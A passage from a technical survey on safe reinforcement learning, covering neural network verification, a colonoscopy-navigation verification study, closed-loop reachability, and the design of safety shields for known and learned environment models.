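The proof works because the network is linear within each case, so the verifier can combine the terms in x before it computes a bound. With the split alone, plain interval bounds still give a maximum of 1 on the upper half, so a verifier that used only those bounds would have to cut that half into smaller pieces. Cutting at 0.6 and 0.8 gives upper bounds of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which just meet the pump's limit. If the limit were exactly 0.5, no number of pieces would be enough, because a piece that runs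 from 0.5 to b always gets an upper bound of at least b, which is above 0.5.

The strongest tools first try to avoid splitting by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For any slope α between 0 and 1, relu(z) is at least αz. Substituting this for the second neuron gives u ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5). With a slope of 0 or 1, this upper bound still reaches 1. With a slope of 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every x, which proves the property in a single step.

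α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, uses gradient ascent to tune such slopes. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem, computes new bounds for each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. This procedure is called branch and bound.

### Why larger networks cost more

The first neuron of the pump network never needed splitting because the water level is never negative, so the neuron is always on. Neurons that can be either on or off within the input region make verification harder. Each can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, or up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network of 300 neurons. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases without checking them individually, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

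There is good reason to think that no verifier can be fast on every network. One set of competition problems uses networks that encode logical formulas, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

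Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so important proofs are worth confirming with a second tool.

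The largest network in a competition is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues show the differences between problem sets:

| Problem set | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
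| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| NN4Sys | Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CORA | Classifying small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |

Some NN4Sys networks are about ten times as large as the CIFAR-100 networks but have far fewer inputs, and the tool settled every problem about them. The comparison is rough because time limits differ and the CIFAR-100 set leaves out the easiest properties. Still, a policy that uses a few sensor readings is a much more realistic candidate for a proof than one that uses camera images.

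Giving a verifier more time doesn't always let it reach a decision. In a test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 image properties and left 2,994 undecided. For one network, it left 14% undecided, even though the network's developers had trained it specifically for provable robustness.

The method that produced a verdict also matters. In 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as verified, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 properties received both verdicts. This conflict may have arisen because one of NNV's methods, which scales to large networks, offers only probabilistic guarantees. Rounding errors can also make tools disagree.

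### Combining a cost budget with proofs: the colonoscopy study

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari et al., 2023) tests whether training under a cost budget produces policies that pass verification more often. The simulated robot is a camera capsule that moves through a model colon at 3 millimetres per second. At each step, the policy turns it up, down, left or right, or keeps it straight. The main danger is perforating the colon wall.

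Verification would have required a lot of computation if the policy had taken a full camera image as input. The researchers therefore divided the image into a four-by-four grid and gave the policy only the average brightness of each square, as 16 numbers between 0 and 1. A bright area usually means the wall is close, because the wall reflects light back to the camera.

There are four properties, one for each direction. For "up", the precondition is that the squares along the top have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the other squares have a brightness between 0 and 0.6. The postcondition is that the policy does not choose "up".

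The researchers trained the unconstrained policies with PPO, the standard algorithm from the previous section, and the constrained ones with its Lagrangian version. The constraint set a budget of 500 steps in contact with the wall, which is stricter than it sounds because a single collision can last for many steps. They trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points on the hardest of four colon models. They then selected 300 per method, favouring high success rates and few collisions, and checked each one with the verifier VeriNet.

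| | Unconstrained (300 policies) | Constrained (300 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Violate "up" | 300 | 221 |
| Violate "down" | 246 | 198 |
| Violate "left" | 80 | 53 |
| Violate "right" | 167 | 161 |
| Satisfy all four properties | 0 | 3 |

Violations were less common among the constrained policies for every property, though the difference for "right" is too small to mean much. The strongest evidence is the "up" property, which 79 constrained policies and no unconstrained ones satisfied. Three constrained policies and no unconstrained ones were fully verified, but this is less convincing. If the training method made no difference and three of the 600 policies passed, all three would be constrained about one time in eight.

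The figures also show that meeting a cost budget is little guarantee of these properties. Averaged over ten training runs, the constrained method brought the cost below 500, yet 297 of the 300 constrained policies would steer towards a bright wall for at least one allowed input. The budget limits contact only in situations the robot gets into, whereas the verifier also covers brightness patterns the robot may never have seen. Corsi and colleagues suggest that policies violated the "up" property so often because the robot had rarely been in that situation during training. For one unconstrained policy, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe action into an unsafe one.

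Verification doesn't prove that the three policies that passed it won't perforate the colon. A policy that always kept the capsule straight would satisfy all four properties, but the capsule would hit the wall at the first bend. The properties also don't apply when two sides of the image are bright at once, as they might be in a sharp corner, or when any square has a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8. All the tests took place in simulation.

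Verification worked as a way to choose between policies. One of the three policies that passed took a shorter path than the unconstrained policy in three of the four colon models, so passing didn't require a less efficient policy. But only one in 100 constrained candidates passed, and the candidates tested were already the best of a much larger number. At that rate, a team would need about 300 preselected candidates for a 95% chance of finding one that passes.

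### Following the closed loop over time

All the properties so far concern a single decision. Whether the tank overflows depends on many decisions in a row and on how the water level responds to them. Suppose 0.2 of the tank's volume drains away each minute. The level then follows the equation:

next level = x + u(x) − 0.2

The level measured each minute must never exceed 0.9. The proof that u ≤ 0.6 doesn't guarantee this, because adding 0.6 to a tank at level 0.8 would make it overflow.

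Reachability analysis computes the set of states that the closed loop can be in after each step. Suppose the level starts anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.5, the pump adds x, so the next level is 2x − 0.2. At 0.5 or above, it adds 1 − x, so the next level is always 0.8. The level is therefore between 0.6 and 0.8 after one minute and exactly 0.8 after two. It stays there because the pump then adds 0.2 per minute and 0.2 drains away, so the requirement holds for every starting level in this range.

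A cruder calculation raises a false alarm. For starting levels between 0.4 and 0.6, the pump adds between 0.4 and 0.5. Treating these ranges as independent gives a next level between 0.6 and 0.9. Repeating the calculation gives a range from 0.5 to 1.1, which suggests that the tank could overflow. The calculation leaves out that the pump adds less when the level is high, and the resulting error grows with every step. Tools such as CORA and NNV therefore describe sets of states with shapes called zonotopes and star sets, which preserve linear relations between quantities.

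A proof that follows the loop for 60 minutes covers only those 60 minutes. To cover all future time, an engineer can look for an invariant set, which is a set of states that the loop can't leave once it is inside. Levels from 0.6 to 0.8 form such a set here, because each of them leads to 0.8. Checking this takes only one step of the loop, so the engineer can attach the tank equation to the network as an extra layer and give the result to an ordinary network verifier. The precondition is that the current level is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the postcondition is that the next level is too.

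Each cersyve problem in the table above combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety certificate, which is another network that defines a proposed invariant set. The verifier has to show that the set contains no unsafe states and that the system never leaves it. α,β-CROWN proved this for six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples for the other six.

A closed-loop proof, unlike one about the network alone, depends on an environment model. If a partly blocked drain let out only 0.05 per minute, the level would settle at 0.95 and break the requirement.

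The VNN-COMP competition focuses on properties of networks alone, while a category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, deals with networks that control systems over time (Sasaki, 2026). Four tools took part in that category in 2026, on 12 benchmarks.

### ACAS Xu: verified properties and simulated collisions

The standard example for both kinds of analysis is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. An early prototype used 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft and an intruder, and outputs scores for five possible advisories, such as turning left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

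Katz and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Verification originally took between seconds and days per problem, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property holds in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

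This is impressive progress, but even 186 proofs wouldn't show that the aircraft avoid each other, because each proof covers only one network. An encounter involves a series of advisories, and the previous advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next one.

Bak and Tran (2022) instead analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to check whether an encounter that starts safely could end in one. Their assumptions favoured the system: sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory instantly, and the intruder flew in a straight line. They still found encounters in which the aircraft collided while following the networks' advice. The result concerns the prototype networks, not later versions of ACAS Xu.

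### Using verification during training

When a trained policy fails verification, its developers can discard it or train it further. To avoid discovering failures only after training, some methods use a verifier's calculations as a training signal.

Certified training adds a penalty based on the bounds. For the pump network, the interval upper bound of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.6 by 0.4. This excess depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce it like any other error. The resulting networks are easier to verify because training has favoured weights for which simple bounds are enough.

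The method can also restrict a network more than necessary. Reducing the weight on relu(x) from 1 to 0.6 would lower the pump's interval bound to 0.6, but it would also lower the true maximum of u from 0.5 to 0.3, half the permitted amount. Image classifiers show a similar loss. One network that Ladner and colleagues list classifies 57% of its test images correctly and is proven robust for 35%. The team behind CORA has applied a related method, which trains on whole sets of inputs, to reinforcement learning.

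Another approach measures how much of the input region violates a property. An ordinary cost signal is often sparse, staying at 0 until the agent does something unsafe, so the agent learns nothing about a danger before encountering it. A verifier can instead calculate the share of inputs satisfying the precondition for which the policy breaks the postcondition. If the pump's limit were 0.4, the network would exceed it for water levels between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a fifth of the range. Training could then reduce this share even if the water had never reached those levels. A 2026 paper in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* replaces sparse cost signals with verified violation measures along these lines.

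Measuring this share takes more work than finding one counterexample, because the verifier has to classify the whole region. Measuring it after every update would be slow for all but small networks, so an estimate may be needed during training.

Developers can also train on the counterexamples. The cersyve tools include a training stage guided by verification. The same idea might help with the "up" property in the colonoscopy study, because it would train the policy on situations it had rarely encountered, but Corsi and colleagues didn't test this.

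With all these methods, the final network still needs its own proof, because every update changes the weights. Training on a property doesn't weaken a later proof of it, since the proof covers every input in the region. However, training does encourage the policy to exploit anything the property doesn't rule out, such as always going straight in the colonoscopy study. If a property holds in only part of the input region, a proof for that part is still useful, because a shield then needs to check the policy's actions only in the rest.

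## Building a shield from a known environment model

An engineer computes a shield from an environment model and a safety requirement. The calculation doesn't involve the policy, so the same shield works for any policy, including one that is still learning.

### From a requirement to a game

The engineer first turns the requirement into an automaton, a machine that follows a run step by step and stores just enough information to detect a violation. With one step per second, five states are enough to track the earlier example, "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The states are closed, open for one second, open for two seconds, open for three or more, and violated. If the valve closes after one or two seconds, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

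The next step combines the automaton with the environment model. Each state of the combined model pairs an environment state with an automaton state, such as "3.5 litres in the tank, valve open for one second". A tank model with 100 water levels and an automaton with five states give up to 500 pairs. Every pair that contains the automaton state "violated" is a bad state. If the tank must also never hold less than one litre, every pair with a lower level is bad too.

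Combining everything in one model matters because the requirements interact. Suppose the open valve drains one litre per second and nothing flows in. If the valve opens when the tank holds 3.5 litres, one of the two requirements will fail within three seconds, although neither fails at the moment it opens. So the shield has to keep the valve closed.

For absolute safety, the engineer then discards the model's probabilities and keeps only the possible outcomes of each action. This turns the model into a two-player "safety game" in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent picks the outcome. Könighofer and colleagues justify this worst-case view on the grounds that there may be too little data to estimate the probabilities, and that the environment may contain hostile agents.

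### Working backwards on a small grid

The calculation starts from the bad states and works backwards to find every state from which the opponent can force a failure. The following grid is a reduced version of a drone example from Könighofer and colleagues.

A building fills rows A to C of column 4. The drone can fly north (N) or east (E), one cell at a time, and a gust can turn either move into a northeast one. Row D lies above the building, and a drone that reaches it is safe from then on.

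1. The first pass looks for cells where every action could hit the building. In 3A and 3B, flying east hits it, and a gust during a northward move blows the drone into it. Both cells are dangerous. Cell 3C isn't, because flying north leads to row D with or without a gust.
2. The second pass treats 3A and 3B as bad as well. From 2A, flying north can end in 3B and flying east can end in 3A or 3B, so 2A is also dangerous. From 2B, flying north leads to 2C or 3C, which are both safe.
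3. The third pass finds no new dangerous cells, so the calculation stops. It has reached a fixed point.

The table shows the result, with the actions that the shield allows in each safe cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row D | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Row C | N, E | N, E | N | Building |
| Row B | N, E | N | Dangerous | Building |
| Row A | N | Dangerous | Dangerous | Building |

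The shield already intervenes in 1A, three cells from the building, because flying east from there could take the drone to 2A. With an efficient algorithm, the time needed to compute the shield grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the model.

### Why checking single actions is enough

The cells that remain form the safe set. Each has at least one allowed action, and every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in the safe set. A shielded drone that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. The shield doesn't have to plan ahead at runtime because the backward passes already account for future steps.

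The same argument shows that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a dangerous state, where the opponent can force a failure whatever the agent does next. Safety requirements therefore have a single most permissive shield, which allows every action that any other safe rule would allow.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* by Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) uses this property for robots that discover obstacles as they move. The method computes a separate shield for each possible obstacle in advance. When the robot detects several obstacles, the method keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow. This can leave a state with no actions, for example if one shield allows only left and another only right, so the method runs the backward passes again on the remaining actions.

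Preparing these shields took minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, while recomputing the shield from scratch was up to five times slower. A few seconds is still a long time for a fast robot. The method treats everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe, so the robot always keeps a safe course within the area it can see.

### Requirements to reach a goal

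The method doesn't work for requirements such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination". Suppose the drone could also hover. Hovering for one more step never makes the destination unreachable, so a check on single actions would always allow it, and the drone might hover forever.

There is no most permissive rule that meets the requirement either. A rule that allows at most ten hovering steps meets it, but so does one with any higher limit, and each increase makes the rule more permissive. Removing the limit altogether breaks the requirement.

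A deadline solves this problem, because "reach the destination within 30 minutes" is a safety requirement, and any violation happens at a definite moment. The automaton then has to count the minutes, which multiplies the number of states by about 30. The alternative is to assume something about the agent. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a random action with some small probability at every step and so eventually tries every route. The shield then only has to keep the agent out of states from which it can't reach the goal, such as a flat battery halfway there. An agent that stops exploring after training no longer satisfies this assumption.

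### Shields that tolerate some risk

Worst-case shields treat a gust that occurs once in a million flights like one that occurs every day. If a sensor can fail, however rarely, there may be no safe set. A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities in the model and allows actions whose risk is below a threshold.

The risk usually covers a limited number of steps, called the horizon. Even an unavoidable failure probability of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.993 over 5,000 steps, so a threshold on the risk over unlimited time would often rule out everything. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure within h steps of state s. It is 1 in bad states, and x₀(s) is 0 in all others. For the remaining cases:

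xₕ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk of a single action is the probability of failure if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It equals the same sum without the minimum.

Suppose gusts in the grid have a probability of 0.05. Flying north from 3B then has a risk of 0.05. Flying east from 2B usually leads to 3B, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Flying north from 2A is dangerous only if two gusts occur in a row, which has a probability of 0.0025. A threshold of 0 gives the same shield as before. A threshold of 0.03 also allows flying north from 2A, and a threshold of 0.05 allows all three actions.

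With a risk threshold of 0.03, no action in state 3B qualifies. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) handles such states by allowing only the lowest-risk actions. Engineers can also specify a fallback such as braking or landing.

This threshold applies to one action at a time, so the risk of a whole run can be much higher. In the four-decision chain, a shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows B every time, and the total risk reaches 0.344 because the check at each decision doesn't include the risks the agent has already taken.

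Lowering the threshold doesn't help in the chain, because at any value below 0.1 the shield never allows B and the agent earns no reward. Longer runs widen the gap between the threshold and the total risk. With 20 decisions and a failure probability of 0.05 for each B, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would let the total risk reach 0.64.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield can address this by tracking the risk over the whole run, but even then it can't always have both properties of worst-case shields. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

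In their counterexample for a limit of 0.5, a fair coin toss sends the agent left or right. On either side, it can choose a harmless action or one that certainly leads to failure.

- A policy that takes the fatal action only on the left fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit.
- A policy that takes it only on the right also fails with probability 0.5.
- A policy that takes it on both sides always fails.

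Suppose the agent has gone left and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks this action, it interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the left, which is safe. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action on the right to stop the policy that is reckless on both sides, but that interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the right.

This is difficult because the limit applies to all the runs a policy could produce, taken together, while the shield observes only one of them. It has no data on what the agent would have done if chance events had turned out differently. The problem disappears at a limit of 0, because then every run has to be safe.

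### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that fill this gap by making an assumption about the unseen runs. At each step, both shields receive the agent's probabilities for all its actions, not just the action it picked.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible in all the runs the shield can't see. It adds up the extra risk along the current run:

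incurred risk = Σ Pr(reaching step k) × (lowest achievable risk after the agent's choice − lowest achievable risk before it)

The shield allows a choice as long as this sum is at most the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it may allow unsafe ones. In the coin-toss example, it allows the fatal action on both sides, because each side contributes only 0.5.

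The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous possible behaviour in the unseen runs. It adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk, and allows a risky choice only once the total reduction brings the risk within the limit. This keeps every policy safe. In the coin-toss example, the shield blocks the fatal action on both sides.

The four-decision chain is easier for both shields if the agent doesn't randomise, because then only one possible run avoids failure. Suppose the agent always proposes B. The optimistic shield allows the first B, which brings the incurred risk to 0.1. A second B would raise it to 0.19, so the shield allows only A from then on. The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.344, and forces the agent to choose A three times. This lowers the highest possible risk to 0.1, so the shield allows B at the last decision.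 With either shield, the failure probability is exactly 0.1 and the agent gets the maximum expected reward of 1.

A saturated shield is a safe shield that can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. The coin-toss example has many. One allows the fatal action only on the left, another only on the right, and others allow it on both sides with limited probability, such as up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly.

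One program builds a shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest choices. It then goes through a log of the agent's behaviour, considering each choice together with the history that led to it. It permits the choice if even the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice considered early can use up risk that a more useful one needs.

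The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, provided it adds new permissions only between episodes. Adding them during an episode would break the guarantee. In the coin-toss example, the agent would immediately receive permission for the fatal action whether it went left or right, so a policy that takes that action on both sides would always fail.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on several simulated tasks. The table shows results for two drone delivery tasks, using an agent trained only for reward. The small task has 1,859 states and a limit of 0.05, and the large one has about 87,000 states and a limit of 0.2. "Allowed" is the share of actions the shield let through.

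| Shield | Small task: risk | Small task: allowed | Large task: risk | Large task: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
| Worst-case | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Threshold on each action | 0.001 | 21% | 0.139 | 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.234 | 81% | 0.586 | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 16% |
| Built from a log | 0.050 | 26% | 0.200 | 74% |
| Built while running | 0.049 | 25% | 0.197 | 73% |

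The optimistic shield far exceeded the limit in both tasks, and the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the worst-case one. The shields built from experience used almost exactly the permitted risk. In the small task, this added little freedom because the shield still blocked three in four actions.

The threshold on each action did best in the large task, where it stayed within the limit and allowed 92% of actions. But it doesn't guarantee staying within the limit. In the small task, the same kind of shield allowed every action, and the risk was 0.240, above the limit of 0.2.

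A shield built from experience can also restrict an agent that is already safe. A more cautious agent in the small task had a risk of only 0.014 without a shield. The shield built from a log of a million steps still blocked about 15% of its actions at a limit of 0.05, compared with 45% for the worst-case shield. Versions based only on the current state, without the history, needed less data in some tasks, but in both drone tasks in the table they allowed barely more than the worst-case shield.

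### The drone experiments

Könighofer and colleagues tested a shield that sets thresholds on single actions. In their first experiment, a drone has to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone, which the shield treats as an opponent trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it took much longer.

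In the second experiment, a drone has to deliver a package while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5%. The wind direction varies from cell to cell. The shields have a 20-step lookahead and use thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, which allowed no risk, it flew all the way round the buildings. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

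These results support allowing a small risk when the worst-case shield forces a long detour. They don't show that a threshold of 0.05 keeps the probability of a crash per delivery below 0.05. The shield applies the threshold separately at each step, as in the four-decision chain, and the experiment counted crashes during training rather than measuring the risk of a finished policy.

### Three designs for continuous states

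Real robots have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so an engineer can't list their states. The engineer can instead divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a single state. For each cell and action, the model must include every cell the system could reach from any point in the starting cell. The backward passes then work as before, and the resulting shield is sound for the continuous system. Corsi and colleagues build their shields for robot navigation this way. They note that the shield may be more restrictive than necessary, and that smaller cells make it less so but take more computation.

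Control engineers have developed other designs. A car approaching a wall illustrates three of them. The car is 15 metres from the wall, drives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/10 metres, so it needs 10 metres to stop from its current speed.

**Control barrier functions.** The engineer writes down a function h that is zero or positive in every state the shield should accept. For the car, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall. This is the distance that would be left after full braking, and its current value is 5 metres. The shield allows an action only if it satisfies:

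dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly the condition allows it to fall, so h never becomes negative. If the policy's action breaks the condition, the shield applies the closest action that satisfies it. For many systems, finding that action is a small optimisation problem that can be solved at every step.

The condition limits the car's acceleration to 5(αh/v − 1). With α = 1, the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. With α = 2, it may keep its speed but not accelerate. A smaller α therefore makes the shield intervene earlier and more gently.

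A valid function is hard to find because some available action must satisfy the condition in every state where h is zero or positive. The distance d alone wouldn't work for the car, because its rate of change depends only on the current speed, which the brakes can't alter instantly. A shield that acts only at intervals also needs a margin for how the state changes between them.

**Reachability value functions.** Instead of guessing a suitable function, a computer can calculate one. The value V(x) is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from state x if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. The calculation repeats this update until V stops changing:

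V(x) ← min( l(x), max over actions u of min over disturbances w of V(f(x, u, w)) )

Here l(x) is the current margin, such as the distance to the wall, and f gives the next state. The equation is the continuous version of the backward passes on the grid. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or positive. The shield leaves the policy's action unchanged if the next state is certain to be in that set. Otherwise it applies the action with the best worst-case value.

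For the car, V is the same function as h. If the brakes might deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the value of V falls from 5 to 2.5 metres, because the calculation uses the weakest braking in the permitted range.

This method finds the largest safe set, but it needs a model of the dynamics and disturbances for the whole state space. Computers usually store V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

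**Forward simulation to a safe stop.** The third design checks only the action the policy has just proposed. The shield simulates one step with that action, followed by a fallback policy such as full braking. It allows the action if the simulated path avoids every obstacle and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as standing still.

Suppose the car's shield checks every half second and the policy selects an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. After half a second the car would be 9.75 metres from the wall at 11 metres per second, and it would need 12.1 metres to stop. The shield rejects the action and brakes. If the policy had selected a constant speed, the car would have had exactly the 10 metres it needed to stop, and the shield would have allowed the action.

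If a check fails, the fallback is still available, because the previous check confirmed that it works from the current state. The car therefore stays safe as long as it starts in a state from which it can stop. This design needs no calculation over the whole state space, so it suits systems with many variables. But it rejects any action that the fallback can't recover from, even if another manoeuvre, such as swerving, would work. It also needs a safe final state, such as a car stopped on an empty road, and stopping isn't an option for an aeroplane in flight.

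| Design | What the engineer must supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | The dynamics and a valid function h | Finding h and proving that the actuators can always satisfy its condition |
| Reachability value function | The dynamics and the range of disturbances over the whole state space | Computation grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Forward simulation | A simulator with known error bounds, a fallback policy and safe final states | The shield is only as permissive as its fallback policy |

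### Scale and current tools

Könighofer and colleagues report that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Much of the reduction in model size comes from leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, a model with 10,000 drone positions, 10,000 possible destinations and 20 temperature readings has two billion states. If only the position affects the risk of a crash, the shield can be built from a model with 10,000 states.

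If even the reduced model is too large, a shield can wait until the agent is running and then check only the states that the agent could reach within the next few steps. Its guarantee then covers only those steps.

Checking an action is fast once the risks are known. In tests by Heck and colleagues, computing the lowest achievable risks took less than a second for every model. Their prototype then answered between about 700 and 3,000 queries per second on one processor core, including the time to simulate the task. Shields built at runtime were the slowest. In the small drone task, their speed fell from 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

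Pranger and Könighofer describe their program Tempest as, to their knowledge, the only available tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. In 2026 they released TempestPy, which connects it to Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments. The user has to provide:

- a model in the PRISM language, a notation for probabilistic systems
- a safety property, such as not reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps
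- a risk threshold
- a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model

TempestPy calculates the risks of every action in every state once, before training, so the user can change the threshold without recalculating them. It supports both pre-shielding and post-shielding.

The new version of Tempest also fixes a gap in the earlier guarantees. The usual way to calculate the risk of failure repeats an update like the one for xₕ(s) and approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, it underestimates the risk and may allow an action it should block. Earlier versions had no sound method for models that combine chance with hostile agents, but the new version uses one by default.

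Even with a sound calculation, TempestPy's threshold applies only to single actions. Limiting the risk of a whole run requires a different kind of shield, such as those Heck and colleagues implemented in their prototype.

TempestPy also stores every state of the model individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add methods that represent many states at once. For now, users have to write the model themselves, except in MiniGridSafe, a set of simple grid environments whose models the software generates automatically. In one of these, an agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls into the lava low throughout training, while the unshielded agent learned to reach the goal but kept falling in.

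## Building a shield when the dynamics must be learned

In the previous section, the engineer knew the probabilities in the environment model, or at least everything that could happen. When this information has to come from data, the guarantee itself holds only with some level of confidence. For example, "the agent fails with probability at most 0.15" becomes "with 95% confidence, the agent fails with probability at most 0.15". To support such a statement, the shield has to be safe in every environment that is plausible given the data.

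### Estimating the risk of one action

Suppose nobody knows how often B fails in the four-decision chain. The limit on the failure probability is now 0.15, because data could never reliably show that an action with a true failure rate of 0.1 meets a limit of 0.1.

An engineer tries B 100 times and counts 10 failures. The estimated rate of 0.1 is within the limit, but building a shield on that estimate would be risky. If the true rate were 0.2, about one such experiment in eight would show a rate of 0.15 or less. A model with hundreds of actions will probably contain several underestimates of this kind, and a shield that relies on point estimates allows those actions.

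Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error around the estimate:

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

N is the number of trials, and δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true rate, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 100 trials, the margin is 0.136, so the interval runs from 0 to about 0.24. The true rate could be above 0.15, so the shield must block even a single use of B. If B fails 1,000 times in 10,000 trials, the interval is about 0.086 to 0.114, and the shield can allow B once. A second use would raise the worst-case risk to 1 − 0.886² = 0.215, so the shield blocks it. At an observed rate of 0.1, the shield can allow B only after 738 trials.

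Other intervals need less data. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures, runs from 0.049 to 0.176 after the first 100 trials. With this interval, the shield would allow B after about 200 trials.

The 95% confidence level applies to the experiment, not to each later run. In up to one experiment in 20, the interval misses the true rate, and a shield built from that interval may exceed the limit for as long as it is in use. Installing that shield on 1,000 robots doesn't average out the error, because they all rely on the same wrong bound.

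Data can't show that a risk is zero, either. If A causes no failures in 1,000 trials, its Clopper–Pearson upper limit is still 0.0037 per use. To treat A as harmless, the engineer has to know in advance either which outcomes are possible or a minimum probability for every possible outcome. If that minimum is 0.01, the engineer can rule out failure at the same confidence level after 368 trials without one.

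### From one action to a whole model

A robust MDP gives each action a set of candidate transition probabilities instead of exact ones. In an interval MDP, the most common kind, each probability has its own interval. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds one by calculating a Hoeffding interval for every transition in a dataset. All the intervals must contain the true probabilities at once, so the paper divides the permitted error probability δ by the number of transitions. The result is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to the confidence level and "approximately" to the width of the intervals.

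For 1,000 transitions and 95% confidence overall, each interval gets δ = 0.00005, which makes it 1.7 times as wide as a single 95% interval from the same number of trials. Learning the model takes many trials mainly because every action in every state needs its own. If each action has two outcomes, the model has 500 state-action pairs. A margin of 0.05 then requires about 2,120 trials for each pair, or more than a million in total.

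The shield assumes the worst probabilities in the set. This adds one operation to the backward calculation from the previous section:

xₕ(s) = min over actions a of max over P in the set of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′)

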